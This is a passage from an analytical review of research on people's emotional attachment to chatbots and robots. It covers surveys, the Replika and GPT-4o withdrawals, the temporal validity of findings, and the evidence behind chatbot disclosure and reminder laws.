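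Yang and Oshio then built a scale with two dimensions, anxiety about getting enough reassurance from an AI and avoidance, which is discomfort with being close to it. Psychologists use similar dimensions to describe how adults behave in relationships. Describing the style of a relationship this way assumes that there is one. Someone who is uncomfortable confiding in ChatGPT would score high on avoidance, but so might someone who has no relationship with ChatGPT and doesn't want one.

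According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, some researchers measure dependence with their own questions about symptoms of addiction, such as craving and withdrawal, and these questions may mix emotional dependence with practical dependence. A programmer who feels lost when a coding assistant goes down could give many of the same answers as someone who feels lost without an AI partner.

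### The case for a looser word

The preprint *What is Digital Attachment?* does not accept that the classic definition of attachment should decide the matter. It argues that researchers tend either to dismiss bonds with AI as addiction or to romanticise them as harmless company. It proposes the alternative term "digital attachment" for any sustained and emotionally invested bond with something that responds, or seems to.

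A looser term is reasonable because Bowlby and Ainsworth were describing infants, who need protection to survive, and few adult friendships would serve all four functions. People can also suffer badly over a bond that doesn't meet the definition. If a company is about to retire a chatbot that thousands of people talk to every night, the number who will be distressed matters more than whether each of them used it as a secure base. A strict yes-or-no test would also hide the difference between mild fondness and a bond around which someone organises their life.

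The drawback of a looser definition is that attachment theory's predictions no longer follow from it. For example, the theory predicts that a secure bond makes people more willing to explore. If "attachment" to a chatbot only means strong feelings about it, there is no reason to expect that benefit, and a company could not use the theory to promise it. *Human-AI attachment*, a review of how people form intimate relationships with AI, notes that some scholars want to keep the classic definition for research on AI, under which the AI must serve as a safe haven and a secure base.

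Relationship science offers another way to describe the bond. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) point out that people and chatbots influence each other and talk often and about many things, as people in close relationships do. A bond can have these features whether or not it is an attachment.

The argument over definitions matters less if researchers report each function separately. If a study found, for example, that 60% of users turn to a chatbot when upset and 10% are distressed without it, readers could apply whichever definition they prefer. The editorial on disrupted bonds suggests also asking whether someone struggles to adapt to losing a particular AI relationship even when an equally capable assistant is available. The answer would help distinguish the programmer with a broken tool from the person who has lost a companion.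 The editorial presents this idea as a hypothesis to test and stresses that a strong bond is not in itself a disorder.

### How many people confide in chatbots

The early Replika studies described a small group of people who had chosen an unusual app. Replika now claims more than 42 million users, and Character.AI reportedly has 20 million monthly users, according to Singapore Management University. Many more people talk about personal matters with general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which they may have started using for work or homework.

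*The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, Elon University, 2026) reports that 27% of US adults who use the internet have had social interactions with language models. The centre surveyed 1,000 of these social users in May 2026. Of those surveyed, 31% consider their chatbot a friend and 39% have told it things they would not tell other people. These groups make up about 8% and 11% of all US adults who use the internet.

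The early finding that some people come to regard a chatbot as a friend **holds** for language models. Showing this doesn't require a comparison group, because the claim is only that such people exist, and many of the users Hwang studied had been talking to their companions for longer than the first few weeks. Some people now also regard chatbots outside companion apps as friends. However, trial results on how these friendships affect people are much less encouraging than users' own accounts.

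Other surveys produce very different figures because they ask different questions. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports that in December 2025, 53.6% of 507 American adults said they used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, and about 15% did so every day. That is twice the share Elon counted as social users, but a person can ask a chatbot for a breathing exercise or a revision timetable without feeling that it is company.

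Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports that nearly half of 3,800 Europeans aged 11 to 25 had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. More of them found it easy to talk about mental health and personal issues with a chatbot (51%) than with a psychologist (37%), but friends (68%) and parents (61%) ranked higher than both. For most of them, the chatbot does not seem to have replaced the people closest to them.

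The surveys that mention attachment need the most careful interpretation. In Germany, 26% of chatbot users sometimes see a chatbot as a key figure in their lives, according to The Star's *More than 50% surveyed in Germany believe AI will change social life* (2026). A larger survey covered 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States. According to Silicon Canals, at least a third reported one or more attachment-related behaviours, and about 21% said a chatbot was their first choice for sharing secrets. In what appears to be the same survey, 35% missed their chatbot after a period without it, according to osna.fm's *Chatbot Bonds*.

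Those behaviours included politeness, which 60% of people reported. Politeness doesn't imply attachment, since people are also polite to bus drivers. Missing the chatbot is a better sign of attachment, though people might only miss its help with work. Telling it secrets before telling anyone else comes closest to using it as a safe haven, but people may do this more for privacy than for comfort.

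Embarrassment could make all these figures too low. Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots hurt more than help people* found in June 2026 that the public had a negative view of using chatbots for support with loneliness or depression. Some of the people Skjuve interviewed also felt stigma about their friendship with Replika.

Intense use is much rarer than occasional use. According to Moen, OpenAI staff analysed more than 3 million conversations and 4,076 survey responses, and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. The heaviest users also showed more signs of emotional dependence. A survey that asks only whether people have ever confided in a chatbot does not distinguish someone who did so once from someone who does so for hours every night.

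## What happened when companies withdrew or changed a companion

When a company withdraws a chatbot, researchers can see what its users do instead of relying on surveys in which people predict whether they would miss it. Distress at separation is part of the definition of attachment, but it is hard to observe while the chatbot is always available.

People who choose to stop using a chatbot have often lost interest already, so their calm is weak evidence of how the people who stay would react to losing it. When a company withdraws a chatbot, devoted and casual users lose it at the same time. Users do not choose the date, so a crisis in someone's own life is unlikely to have caused both the separation and the distress. But people also get upset when they lose a useful tool, so researchers still have to find out what users miss.

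### Tamagotchi deaths and AIBO funerals

A neglected Tamagotchi could die without the company withdrawing anything, and its owner could start a new one by pressing a button. Newspapers in the late 1990s described children crying and parents looking after the toys during school hours. Children also posted epitaphs in online graveyards, though some probably enjoyed writing them. Nobody measured how many children were upset or for how long. A child who had forgotten to feed the creature may have felt guilty rather than bereaved.

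AIBO owners lost their robots more slowly. Sony ended production in 2006 and repairs in 2014, but each robot dog kept working until a part failed. A-Fun, a repair company that employed former Sony engineers, kept some working with parts from donated robots. From 2015, it arranged group funerals for the donated robots at Kofuku-ji, a Buddhist temple in Isumi, near Tokyo, before dismantling them. By 2018, press reports put the number of robots given funerals at about 800.

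The funerals for Sony's AIBO robots certainly took place, because news agencies photographed them. There is much less evidence of what the owners felt, and it comes mostly from journalists' interviews with a few of them. Japanese temples also hold memorial services for old dolls and sewing needles, so a funeral doesn't imply that the owner thought of AIBO as alive. Sony had sold about 150,000 of the robots, and roughly one in 200 had a funeral. Other owners may have grieved privately or not at all.

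Mourning language can also mislead about attachment. For *Death of a Robot* (2020), Carter, Reig and colleagues showed participants anonymised Twitter posts about the end of people, animals, robots and other objects, and asked what each post was about. Participants took most of the posts to be about humans. Yet one of the robots was Opportunity, a Mars rover that hardly any of the posters could have seen, let alone lived with.

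### Replika's update of February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to minors. The company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning them. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), a companion that used to flirt back now said "let's change the subject". Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. Seven weeks later, the company let people who had signed up before February restore their old companion.

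Replika ran mostly on language models by then, so the episode can't show how people react to losing a scripted chatbot.

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, the number of posts a day rose from 93 to 374, and the number of negative posts from 23 to 141. To check for a seasonal effect, the researchers looked at the same weeks in 2022. The share of posts that were negative fell by one percentage point in 2022 and rose by 11 in 2023. It did not rise after another Replika update in June 2023, so people weren't complaining about every change.

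The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. Sixty-five expressed sadness explicitly, and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the user's Replika. After the update, about 43 posts a day were classified as sad. If 40% of those were about a lost companion, such posts made up around 5% of all posts. That is a low estimate of mourning, because some posts classified as angry or fearful may also have been about loss.

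Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Many users had paid for the feature the company removed, and some of the anger was what any company would face for doing that.

### Imagining the loss of a companion

The same group ran surveys and experiments to test whether losing a companion differs from losing any other product. In one, 120 Replika users imagined that various things they used or owned no longer existed. They expected to mourn Replika (64 on a 100-point scale) more than a favourite brand (47) but less than a pet (75). They expected losing their favourite app to disappoint them about as much as losing Replika, and the two losses differed only in how much they expected to mourn. But the researchers recruited through Replika's official channels, with help from its chief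 executive, and probably reached its most loyal users.

In another experiment, 320 people who had used at least one of several companion apps imagined an update that either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and uninterested in them. Half of each group read that they could restore the original.

| Expected mourning, out of 100 | No way back | Original could be restored |
|---|---|---|
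| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turned cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The researchers assigned the updates at random, so the coldness caused the difference in expected mourning. The option to restore the original companion removed only part of that difference. When the companion had not changed, offering this option made people slightly more uneasy, perhaps because they suspected a hidden change.

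In a third experiment, even an update that only improved the companion's grasp of language raised expected mourning slightly, from 14 to 21. Expected mourning rose to 40 when the improved companion could also be in love with 600 other users at once. A company may therefore upset some people by releasing a better model. But all three experiments measured what people imagined they would feel, and they may react differently to a real loss.

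### Replika and ChatGPT compared

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. It restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, after they protested.

De Freitas's group compared this change with Replika's in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, from the 30 days before and after each update. Boles reports that posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss increased in both cases. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become "someone else".

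| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after | 38% | 33% |
| Rise in percentage points | 25 | 13 |
| Share after, as a multiple of share before | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| What changed | Erotic role-play removed; companions rebuffed advances | A different model, reportedly colder and less flattering |
| Notice | None | GPT-5 advertised beforehand, but some users said they had no warning of losing GPT-4o |
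| Purpose of the product | Friendship and romance | General assistance |
| Forum | Mostly people with a companion | People who use ChatGPT for anything |
| Time until the old version returned | About seven weeks | Days, for paying users |

The rise was nearly twice as large for Replika, but the table lists too many differences to attribute this to any one. Being rebuffed by a romantic partner may hurt more than a change of tone. The ChatGPT forum also includes programmers and students, who may have been complaining about GPT-5's answers rather than a lost bond. And many ChatGPT users had GPT-4o back for most of the 30-day "after" period, while Replika's users had to do without the old version throughout.

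The size of Replika's rise in negative posts is uncertain. The daily counts in the group's earlier paper imply that the share of negative posts rose from about 25%, not 13%, before the update to 38% afterwards, a 13-point rise that matches ChatGPT's. The group may have chosen or classified posts differently in the two papers. Both papers show a clear increase, but the difference between Replika's and ChatGPT's increases is less certain than the headline percentages suggest.

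Among posts that expressed attachment-related loss, about 20% on the Replika forums and 15% on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These percentages don't measure how many users became ill, because they cover only posts about loss and, as De Freitas points out, the study identified words rather than clinical diagnoses.

### What the #Keep4o protesters missed

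The hashtag #Keep4o spread on X within hours of GPT-4o's removal. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and coded, among other things, whether it expressed reliance on GPT-4o for work or a relationship with it. The breakdown below is calculated from the study's totals.

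| What the post expressed | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Relational attachment only | 309 | 21% |
| Reliance for work only | 99 | 7% |
| Both | 93 | 6% |
| Neither | 981 | 66% |

About 27% of the posts expressed a relationship with the model, and 13% expressed reliance on it for work. Nearly half of the posts about work, 93 in all, also described a relationship. If the two were unrelated, only about 52 posts would have mentioned both, which suggests that they tend to go together, though longer posts had more room for both and this may explain some of the overlap. One person described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business, and it is hard to say whether that person lost a relationship or help with work.

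Lai uses "relational attachment" more loosely than the definition based on the four functions, but some posts come close to the strict meaning. In one, a user called GPT-4o "my safe haven", and in another, a user said it brought comfort whenever they felt low. In a third, a user refused a substitute for a companion called Rui, writing, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This user was attached to something more specific than the service, since ChatGPT still worked and could have played Rui with another model.

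Many people were also angry that OpenAI had decided for them. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to demand rights or a say in the decision (28% versus 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. So some of the protest was about how OpenAI behaved, and people with no bond to the model could reasonably have objected too.

The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of almost four each. They were also public appeals to a company that might change its mind, so the posters had a reason to make their grief sound as strong as possible.

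The share of posts about attachment depends heavily on whose posts researchers read. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which covered only the first 48 hours after the switch, found that 78% of Japanese posts and 38% of English ones framed the loss in terms of attachment. The study suggests that some language communities express loss sooner than others, but the two groups of posters may have differed in other ways, such as what they used ChatGPT for.

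### The retirement of February 2026

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used 61,846 original posts on X to follow the protest from August 2025 to March 2026. People wanted to keep GPT-4o because of relationships they had built over time, but also because they thought its replacements were inadequate or the company's decisions were unreasonable.

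Khan and Blagrove describe a model's retirement as an abrupt, unannounced separation that all users experience at once. That description fits GPT-4o's first removal in August 2025 better than its final retirement in February, because by then users had already lost the model once and got it back. OpenAI had also confirmed in September that ChatGPT might switch models partway through an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Some people may therefore have felt that they were losing GPT-4o gradually. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) calls this kind of loss ambiguous, because a companion can seem dead to its user while remaining technically available.

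No one appears to have compared users' distress in February with their distress in August. The comparison would help show whether advance notice reduces distress, because the model and most of the community were the same both times.

OpenAI said it had built GPT-4o's warmth into its newer models, according to Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*. Four people with AI companions told Semafor that the new models communicated differently. One woman, who considered herself married to her ChatGPT companion, was working with a therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight.

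Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the protesters' claim that the newer models had lost their empathy. They sent the same scripted messages, in 14 emotional scenarios, to GPT-4o and two later models, and had an AI system score the replies out of 10. Empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but gave slightly less safe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

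Users may still have noticed a real change. Every model scored close to the top of the scale on empathy, which left little room for a difference to appear. GPT-5-mini is also a smaller model than the GPT-5 that many protesters were complaining about. And a scripted conversation of ten messages contains none of the private jokes and habits that a user might miss, so a replacement could show as much empathy in the test and still seem unfamiliar to someone who knew the old model well.

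### Companions inside Chinese assistants

China's withdrawals of July 2026 offer another test of whether people mourn a character inside a general assistant. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen are general assistants that had also let users create characters with fixed personalities. New rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July, and both companies removed the characters but kept the assistants. According to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026), Doubao's users had 12 days' notice before the humanlike characters were removed, and Qwen's had six.

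Li Linlin, 24, cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that another user, surnamed Chen, had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a Doubao character she modelled on an ex-boyfriend. She moved her data to ByteDance's companion app and then paid for a new version of the character elsewhere, but neither felt the same.

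Chen could still use Doubao and had two substitutes for the character, but she still missed the original. Turkle thought she saw the same loyalty to one particular figure in children who wanted their own Furby repaired. Chen's case is better evidence of it because she tried the replacements first. She also called her use an addiction and said it had made her cling to the past.

However, Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June 2026, so journalists looking for grieving users would find some even if grief was rare. Neither news report includes an estimate of how many users had a character they cared about.

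### Ordinary users who lose their assistant

Forums can exaggerate how common mourning is, since people who don't mind an update rarely write about it. But Khan and Blagrove note that society doesn't recognise grief for a machine, so people who mourn may play it down to avoid being judged. Posts alone can't show whether forums overstate or understate mourning overall.

Zhao and colleagues had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks. The trial is a useful contrast because the researchers chose the participants. Giving up AI had no significant effect on their emotional state. The trial was sensitive enough to detect a fall in loneliness of a tenth of a standard deviation, so it would probably have detected widespread distress. The people who had used ChatGPT longest did not seem to suffer more, and their loneliness fell the most.

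But these participants knew they would get their assistants back. They had also agreed beforehand to stop in return for $40 a week, which someone who considers ChatGPT their husband would probably refuse to do. A fifth of them had never used AI socially. The trial therefore provides a good deal of evidence about typical users but almost none about the kind of person who posted under #Keep4o.

HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* reports that Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general assistant rated it below their human relationships. The Replika users came from fan forums and felt about as close to their colleagues as to apps and brands, so they were an unusual group even among people with companions.

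Some people mourn a machine when a company takes it away, and this finding holds for language models, including those in general assistants. The evidence comes from group funerals for AIBO robots, a few AIBO owners' accounts to journalists, and posts about Replika and GPT-4o. Research has not established that mourning is a typical reaction to losing a robot or companion app, and the trial by Zhao and colleagues is evidence against this for general assistants.

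How someone uses a product seems to matter more than what the company calls it. Rui's user and Chen had both made a companion inside an app that millions of others use for homework and email. A company that retires a general-purpose model can't tell from the product's purpose how many people with companions it will affect.

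## Why evidence about people and machines goes out of date, and which safety claims depend on it

Replika's users in 2023 and ChatGPT's in 2025 protested about different products, so researchers can't assume that findings about one group apply to the other. Most evidence on attachment to machines has the same problem, because nearly every study describes a product that has since changed. The political scientist Kevin Munger uses the term "temporal validity" for how far a finding from one period remains true in a later one.

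### Knowledge that decays

Social scientists who want to know whether a result from one town would hold in another can visit the second town and compare it with the first. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, points out that nobody can make this comparison with the future. For example, studies of government censorship before the mid-2000s couldn't show how well it would work once protesters had smartphones, however large their samples, because nobody in those studies had one.

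Some findings go out of date slowly. Munger describes a project on family size that used 166 country-years of census data. With data from more than 50 country-years, the researchers could generally predict the result for another country or year, although a new law limiting families to two children would have made the prediction wrong. Research on attachment to machines has far fewer than 50 comparable datasets, and chatbots change much faster than families do.

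Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, think Munger is too pessimistic. They respond to a 2023 version of the argument, which concludes that researchers who refuse to make strong assumptions cannot generalise to the future at all. They reply that even a well-run experiment needs strong assumptions, for instance that treating one participant doesn't affect another. They also argue that a rule can be useful even if it is often wrong. For example, doctors still look for a microbe because of germ theory, though many diseases don't involve one.

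The best objection is that findings about people often stop being true because people learn and adapt, which researchers can study as it happens. This holds when the change comes from familiarity, since researchers can follow the same users as they get used to a chatbot. It helps less when the change comes from more capable machines, because nobody can test people's reactions to a machine that doesn't exist yet, though a hidden person can sometimes stand in for it, as in Ho's experiment.

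### Five ways a finding ages

Findings about people and machines can go out of date in at least five ways:

- The machine changes. Ho's team needed a person to write replies in 2018 that a language model could have written by 2024.
- Users grow familiar with it. Stanford students in the 1990s rated a computer more kindly to its face, but Dutch participants in 2022 did not, perhaps because computers were no longer new to them.
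- Different people use it. Skjuve's group interviewed 18 people who had befriended an unusual app, whereas about a quarter of American internet users now have social conversations with language models.
- The product's rules change. A survey of Replika users in January 2023 would have described an app that allowed erotic role-play, which the company removed in February.
- The questions change meaning. Missing an AI once suggested fondness for a companion, but a programmer whose coding assistant is down could now report the same thing.

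A newer questionnaire, in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), partly avoids the problem with changing questions. One item asks whether people are "deeply emotionally dependent" on interacting with the AI, which few programmers would say about a coding assistant. But "the AI" is still ambiguous. For a Replika user in 2021 it meant one named companion, while a ChatGPT user today could take it to mean a character, a particular model or the whole service.

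The size of an effect therefore depends on at least four things:

effect = *f*(capability, familiarity, population, setting)

Capability is what the machine can do, familiarity is how used people are to such machines, and population is who uses them. Setting includes where and why people use the product, and the product's rules. If a question changes meaning, the effect stays the same, but the score researchers use to measure it becomes misleading.

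### When two changes cancel out

Suppose researchers measure how much closer people feel to a chatbot after talking to it than after reading its messages to someone else. They run the experiment in 2016 and again in 2026, with the same kind of people in the same kind of laboratory. Only the machine's capability (*C*) and people's familiarity with chatbots (*F*) differ. In this invented example, the effect in standard deviations is:

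effect = 0.30 + 0.05*C* − 0.04*F*

In 2016, *C* is 2 and *F* is 1, so the effect is 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.04, or 0.36. By 2026, *C* has risen to 10 and *F* to 11, which gives 0.30 + 0.50 − 0.44, or 0.36 again.

| | 2016 machine | 2026 machine |
|---|---|---|
| People as familiar with chatbots as in 2016 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| People as familiar with chatbots as in 2026 | −0.04 | 0.36 |

The two studies found the same effect only because two changes happened to cancel out. Better machines raised the effect by 0.40, and familiarity lowered it by 0.40. A reviewer would probably call the finding robust, but the agreement doesn't help predict later effects. The effect will be 0.76 if machines improve by another 8 points while familiarity stays the same, and −0.04 if machines stop improving and familiarity rises by another 10 points.

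Real influences are unlikely to combine so simply. For instance, people who are used to chatbots might respond more strongly to an improvement because they notice it. But the example shows why matching results need as much explanation as conflicting ones. The AI label reduced fear of judgement by similar amounts in 2014 and 2021. The effect may be stable, or two changes in the years between may have offset each other.

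### A biology trial with mid-2025 models

A dated result is easier to interpret when the likely changes mostly push it in one direction. One example from outside attachment research is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet without AI, and the rest could also use then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

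Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is reasonable evidence against a very large benefit in mid-2025, but not against a modest one.

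The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. The models changed even during the trial, with participants gaining access to GPT-5 about two weeks before it ended. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology models released since then make fewer such errors. Users may also get better help as they gain practice. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

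In the invented chatbot example, capability and familiarity had opposite effects. Here, both should increase the benefit, so the 2025 estimate is more likely to be too low than too high for a later model. The main reason it could be too high is that the trial's models ran without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), and a member of the public may get less help from a product that has them.

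Anyone who cites the trial as proof that AI doesn't help novices with such work should therefore add "in mid-2025". Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that a leading model could do. The success rate without AI should stay accurate for longer, because the laboratory work has not become easier.

### No longer true, or never true

When an old finding fails to replicate decades later, the failure alone can't show whether the world has changed or the original was wrong. For example, a 2022 replication of the politeness effect should find nothing whether the effect had faded since the 1990s or had never existed.

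The original result is more informative, but only if we know how many other attempts there were. Suppose a small study has a 50% chance of a significant result if the effect is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. One significant result then favours a real effect by 10 to 1. But suppose ten teams ran the study and only a significant result reached a journal. At least one team would get a significant result almost always if the effect were real, and 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if it weren't, so the published result favours a real effect by only 2.5 to 1. We could therefore learn more about the original effect from records of unpublished attempts from the 1990s than from another replication today.

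Results from the years in between would help too. A gradual decline over twenty years would suggest that the effect faded, while a series of well-run studies that found no effect, starting soon after the original, would suggest that it never existed. Researchers could also test people who have hardly used computers. If the effect appears among them but not among experienced users, familiarity is a likely explanation, although people who have avoided computers until now probably differ from others in age, income and other ways.

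Researchers can also run an old machine again, as Jones and Bergen did with ELIZA for a different purpose. Judges mistook ELIZA for a human about equally often in 2023, 2024 and 2025, so two more years of talking to language models seem to have made little difference to how human it appeared, though nobody has a comparable figure from the 1960s.

A third possibility is that the effect still exists but the old test no longer detects it. For example, people who think that all computers share data may be polite to every computer in the room. Munger makes the related point that replication always depends on a judgement that the new situation is similar enough to the old one, which researchers can't make from statistics alone.

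Researchers rarely try to replicate findings about people and computers. In *Is Once Enough?*, Hornbæk, Sander and colleagues examined 891 papers on human-computer interaction and found that 3%, or roughly 27, tried to replicate an earlier result. Those replications typically confirmed the earlier finding. This count is also old, since the papers date from 2008 to 2010.

There seems to be no newer count of replications across human-computer interaction. Arefin and Swan (2025), in *The State of Replication at IEEE ISMAR and IEEE VR*, knew of no other survey of replication in the field. Replication is also rare in computing education, a neighbouring field. *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (Garcia, Lovellette and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 review that found 54 replications among 2,269 papers from 2009 to 2018, or 2.4%. At such rates, a finding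 can go out of date long before anyone checks it, and people will keep citing it.

### Whether attached users will resist a model's retirement

Some of these ageing findings support claims about AI safety, such as the claim that attached users will oppose retiring a model. Their opposition would matter most if a company had to withdraw a model quickly because it had turned out to be dangerous.

*All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind review of the risks of human-like AI, describes an early form of this resistance. It cites a 2018 study in which people who felt close to their voice assistant were reluctant to replace it with an equally capable one. But most voice assistants at the time picked their replies from stored sets, and reluctance to switch products is much milder than campaigning against a company's decision.

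The protests over GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026 are much better evidence. Users did what the claim predicts, although they delayed the retirement by only six months. But the studies by Lai and Wu count posts, so they can't show what share of GPT-4o's users objected.

OpenAI was replacing a product rather than withdrawing a dangerous one, and users might accept a withdrawal more readily if they understood the danger. Two other episodes suggest that some would not. Regulators had prompted both Replika's update and the Chinese withdrawals, and users still mourned their companions. But those users may not have thought that they were at risk themselves.

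Experiments have studied related behavior but have not answered this question. At the end of the month-long trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish the study immediately. The researchers treated choosing to say goodbye as a sign of attachment, but someone can want to say goodbye without wanting to stop the shutdown.

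### Whether attachment makes people easier to influence

Akbulut and colleagues also argue that trusting an AI and becoming attached to it can leave users vulnerable to manipulation, and that this becomes more likely as AI grows more capable. As evidence that users form such bonds, they cite the Replika interviews by Skjuve's group and by Xie and Pentina, all from 2021 or earlier. Neither study tested whether closeness made users easier to persuade.

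More recent reviews still draw on evidence of a similar age. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, an overview from September 2026, warns that attached users may put an AI's answers above human advice. For emotional dependence, it cites Laestadius and colleagues' study of Replika posts from 2017 to 2021 and OpenAI's early testing of GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024, when testers said things such as "This is our last day together". OpenAI wrote at the time that these remarks appeared benign and called for more research.

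There is strong evidence that chatbots can influence people who are not attached to them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. After their first two to six exchanges with it, people who saw no label had moved 12.6 points towards its position on a 100-point scale.

Attachment might add to this influence, since people often listen to those they are close to, but this remains untested. The effect could be small if a stranger with good arguments is already persuasive. To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign people to form stronger or weaker bonds with the same chatbot, then have it try to change their minds.

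### What reminder laws assume

The claim that reminders protect users has already influenced legislation. An early version of California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, would have required that every user be reminded the chatbot was not human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), which analyzes that version, says the reminders were meant to "counteract" problems such as addiction and harm to users' relationships. It supports its concerns with news reports about lawsuits and suicides, a magazine essay and OpenAI's report on GPT-4o, which were all recent (from 2024) but did not test reminders.

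The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *Companion chatbots* (2025), traces the technology to ELIZA and cites a 2023 study for the claim that even a basic chatbot for ordering coffee can create an emotional connection. Its separate reason for reminders is that people may not be able to tell they are talking to a machine.

The evidence for these two purposes differs. Recent Turing tests support the worry about deception. But most users of companion chatbots already know they are talking to a machine, so a reminder would have to protect them in some way other than informing them.

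The final law is narrower than the bill. Operators must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if it could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). The law firm adds that companies may choose to tell everyone, because the test is unclear and users can sue. Operators now have to send the three-hourly reminder only to users they know are minors, and it must also suggest a break, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*.

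The law, then, mostly treats disclosure to adults as a remedy for deception, while its rule for minors rests on the assumption that a reminder also helps someone who has already been told. But the reminder comes only after three hours. Average use of Character.AI is around two hours a day, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, so the average user would not see a reminder even if they spent the whole two hours in one conversation.

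### Tests of the AI label

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their persuasion experiment in late July 2026, just before the EU's AI Act began requiring providers, on 2 August, to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent AI label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions to change the person's mind and conceal that aim.

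| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label had no meaningful effect on persuasion, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also did not make people feel noticeably colder towards the chatbot. Of those who saw the label, 98% remembered it, but 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew that they had been talking to an AI.

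Earlier experiments found that labels change how people feel, but most compared an AI label with a human one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared an AI label with no label, which is closer to what a reminder law changes. Their result may also show how findings go out of date as people become familiar with chatbots. Nearly three in ten people in the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing an AI label, perhaps because they had assumed from the start that the chatbot was an AI.

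The experiment can't settle whether reminders protect users of companion chatbots, because it lasted a few exchanges, concerned politics and involved no bond. A reminder might still interrupt a long session or prompt someone to go to bed, even if it doesn't change what they believe. Researchers interviewed in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) think reminders could help people who use chatbots compulsively, and one of them, Karen Shen, says some users don't know that chatbots aren't real.

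Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo take the opposite view in a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They argue that people often confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human, and that confiding then brings them closer to it. A reminder could therefore strengthen the attachment it was supposed to weaken. A reminder that their only source of support isn't a person could also hurt isolated people, and the researchers fear that it could contribute to suicidal thoughts in extreme cases.

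Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument is no better tested than the laws they criticise, because no one has shown that repeated reminders increase disclosure or attachment. They themselves call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

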